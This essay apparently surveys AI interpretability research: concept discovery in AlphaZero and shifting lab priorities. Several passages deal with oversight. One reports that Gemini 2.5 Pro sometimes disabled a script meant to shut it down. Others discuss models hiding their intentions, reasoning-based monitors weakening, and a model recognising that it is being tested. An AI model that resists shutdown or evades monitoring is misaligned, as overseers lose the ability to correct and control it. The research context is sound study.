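
The curve was conjectured, not measured, and its horizontal axis is hard to define. A language model can be far better than most people at one task and worse at another, so it has no single distance from human level. Different parts of the same model could lie at different points on the curve.

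Cammarata's work on image classifiers adds another doubt. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Much of what looked like a confused stage of learning may therefore have come from poor design. Cammarata also reports that the neurons of language models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, are about as readable as those of Qwen3-32B.

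That result is encouraging, but it does not rule out alien concepts. A model can be very large without having many concepts that people lack. If such concepts exist, they may be among the few per cent of neuron roles that Cammarata's team could not explain, or lie in how familiar neurons work together.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good test of the far end of the curve, because programs have played far better than people for many years. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for concepts that people did not already have.

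"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated the network's preferred line of play from worse alternatives. It kept a concept only if another network could learn it from example positions, and then looked for signs that the concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four did better on new positions of the same kinds. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that people lack but could learn.

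The grandmasters learned from examples and did not need a name for each concept. This matters for premise 4 because people can then learn something about a new mechanism even when no existing label fits. The same approach could improve Jiralerspong and Bricken's method, whose pipeline currently discards features that a language model cannot explain in words.

But the study had only four players, and the researchers had already discarded any concept that another network could not learn. It therefore shows that people can learn some superhuman concepts, not that they can learn most of them. The players were also among the best in the world, and a stronger chess program could check their moves. There would be no comparable way to check answers about an unfamiliar strategy for influencing people over a long conversation, and the wrong kind of practice could be harmful.

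### How the laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering towards research that it could test on specific safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that progress on the more ambitious goal had been disappointing, including the team's own. Dictionaries still lose information, and today's important behaviours involve long reasoning and many interactions with tools, which existing techniques handle poorly. Ablations can also be misleading, because other parts of a network may compensate when researchers disable one.

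The team recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the researchers did not need to examine its internals.

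That advice depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave the decline of monitoring based on written reasoning as a reason to invest more in looking inside models. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. So the simplest method is not always the one most likely to carry over to a new model.

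Anthropic's team had also moved away from trying to explain networks completely, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving practical. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also wants to find the causes of recent incidents and anticipate how training will affect future models' alignment.

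Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in a personal essay in December 2025. Gao compares understanding a network's mechanisms to using a proper debugger instead of inserting print statements and guessing. The difference matters most when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, as they would if the model were hiding its intentions. Gao also sees progress, including OpenAI's work on models with mostly zero weights and much simpler circuits. The Google DeepMind team responds to this kind of hope by saying that inherently interpretable models show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use.

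Part of Gao's case is that future systems will probably differ greatly from today's, so researchers should prefer knowledge that will still apply. Gao argues that the better researchers understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working, or at least the more likely they are to have some warning before it fails.

The Google DeepMind team also cares about transfer but draws a different conclusion. It avoids relying on tiny models such as GPT-2 small, whose quirks may not generalise, and tests methods on the current models most like the future ones it worries about. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can plan the most important scientific discoveries this way, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories.

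Lindsey's argument about monitoring mainly concerns what Anthropic needs to know about its present models. But the company relies on transfer elsewhere. In its August 2026 risk report, it claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the models the report covers. Such experience would be least reliable if capabilities changed suddenly with scale, which Anthropic concedes is possible.

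So far, simple methods have the better record on new behaviour in frontier models, such as Sonnet 4.5 recognising that it is being tested. Nobody has been able to test Gao's approach in a comparable way, because nobody has a complete explanation of a frontier model to carry over to the next one.
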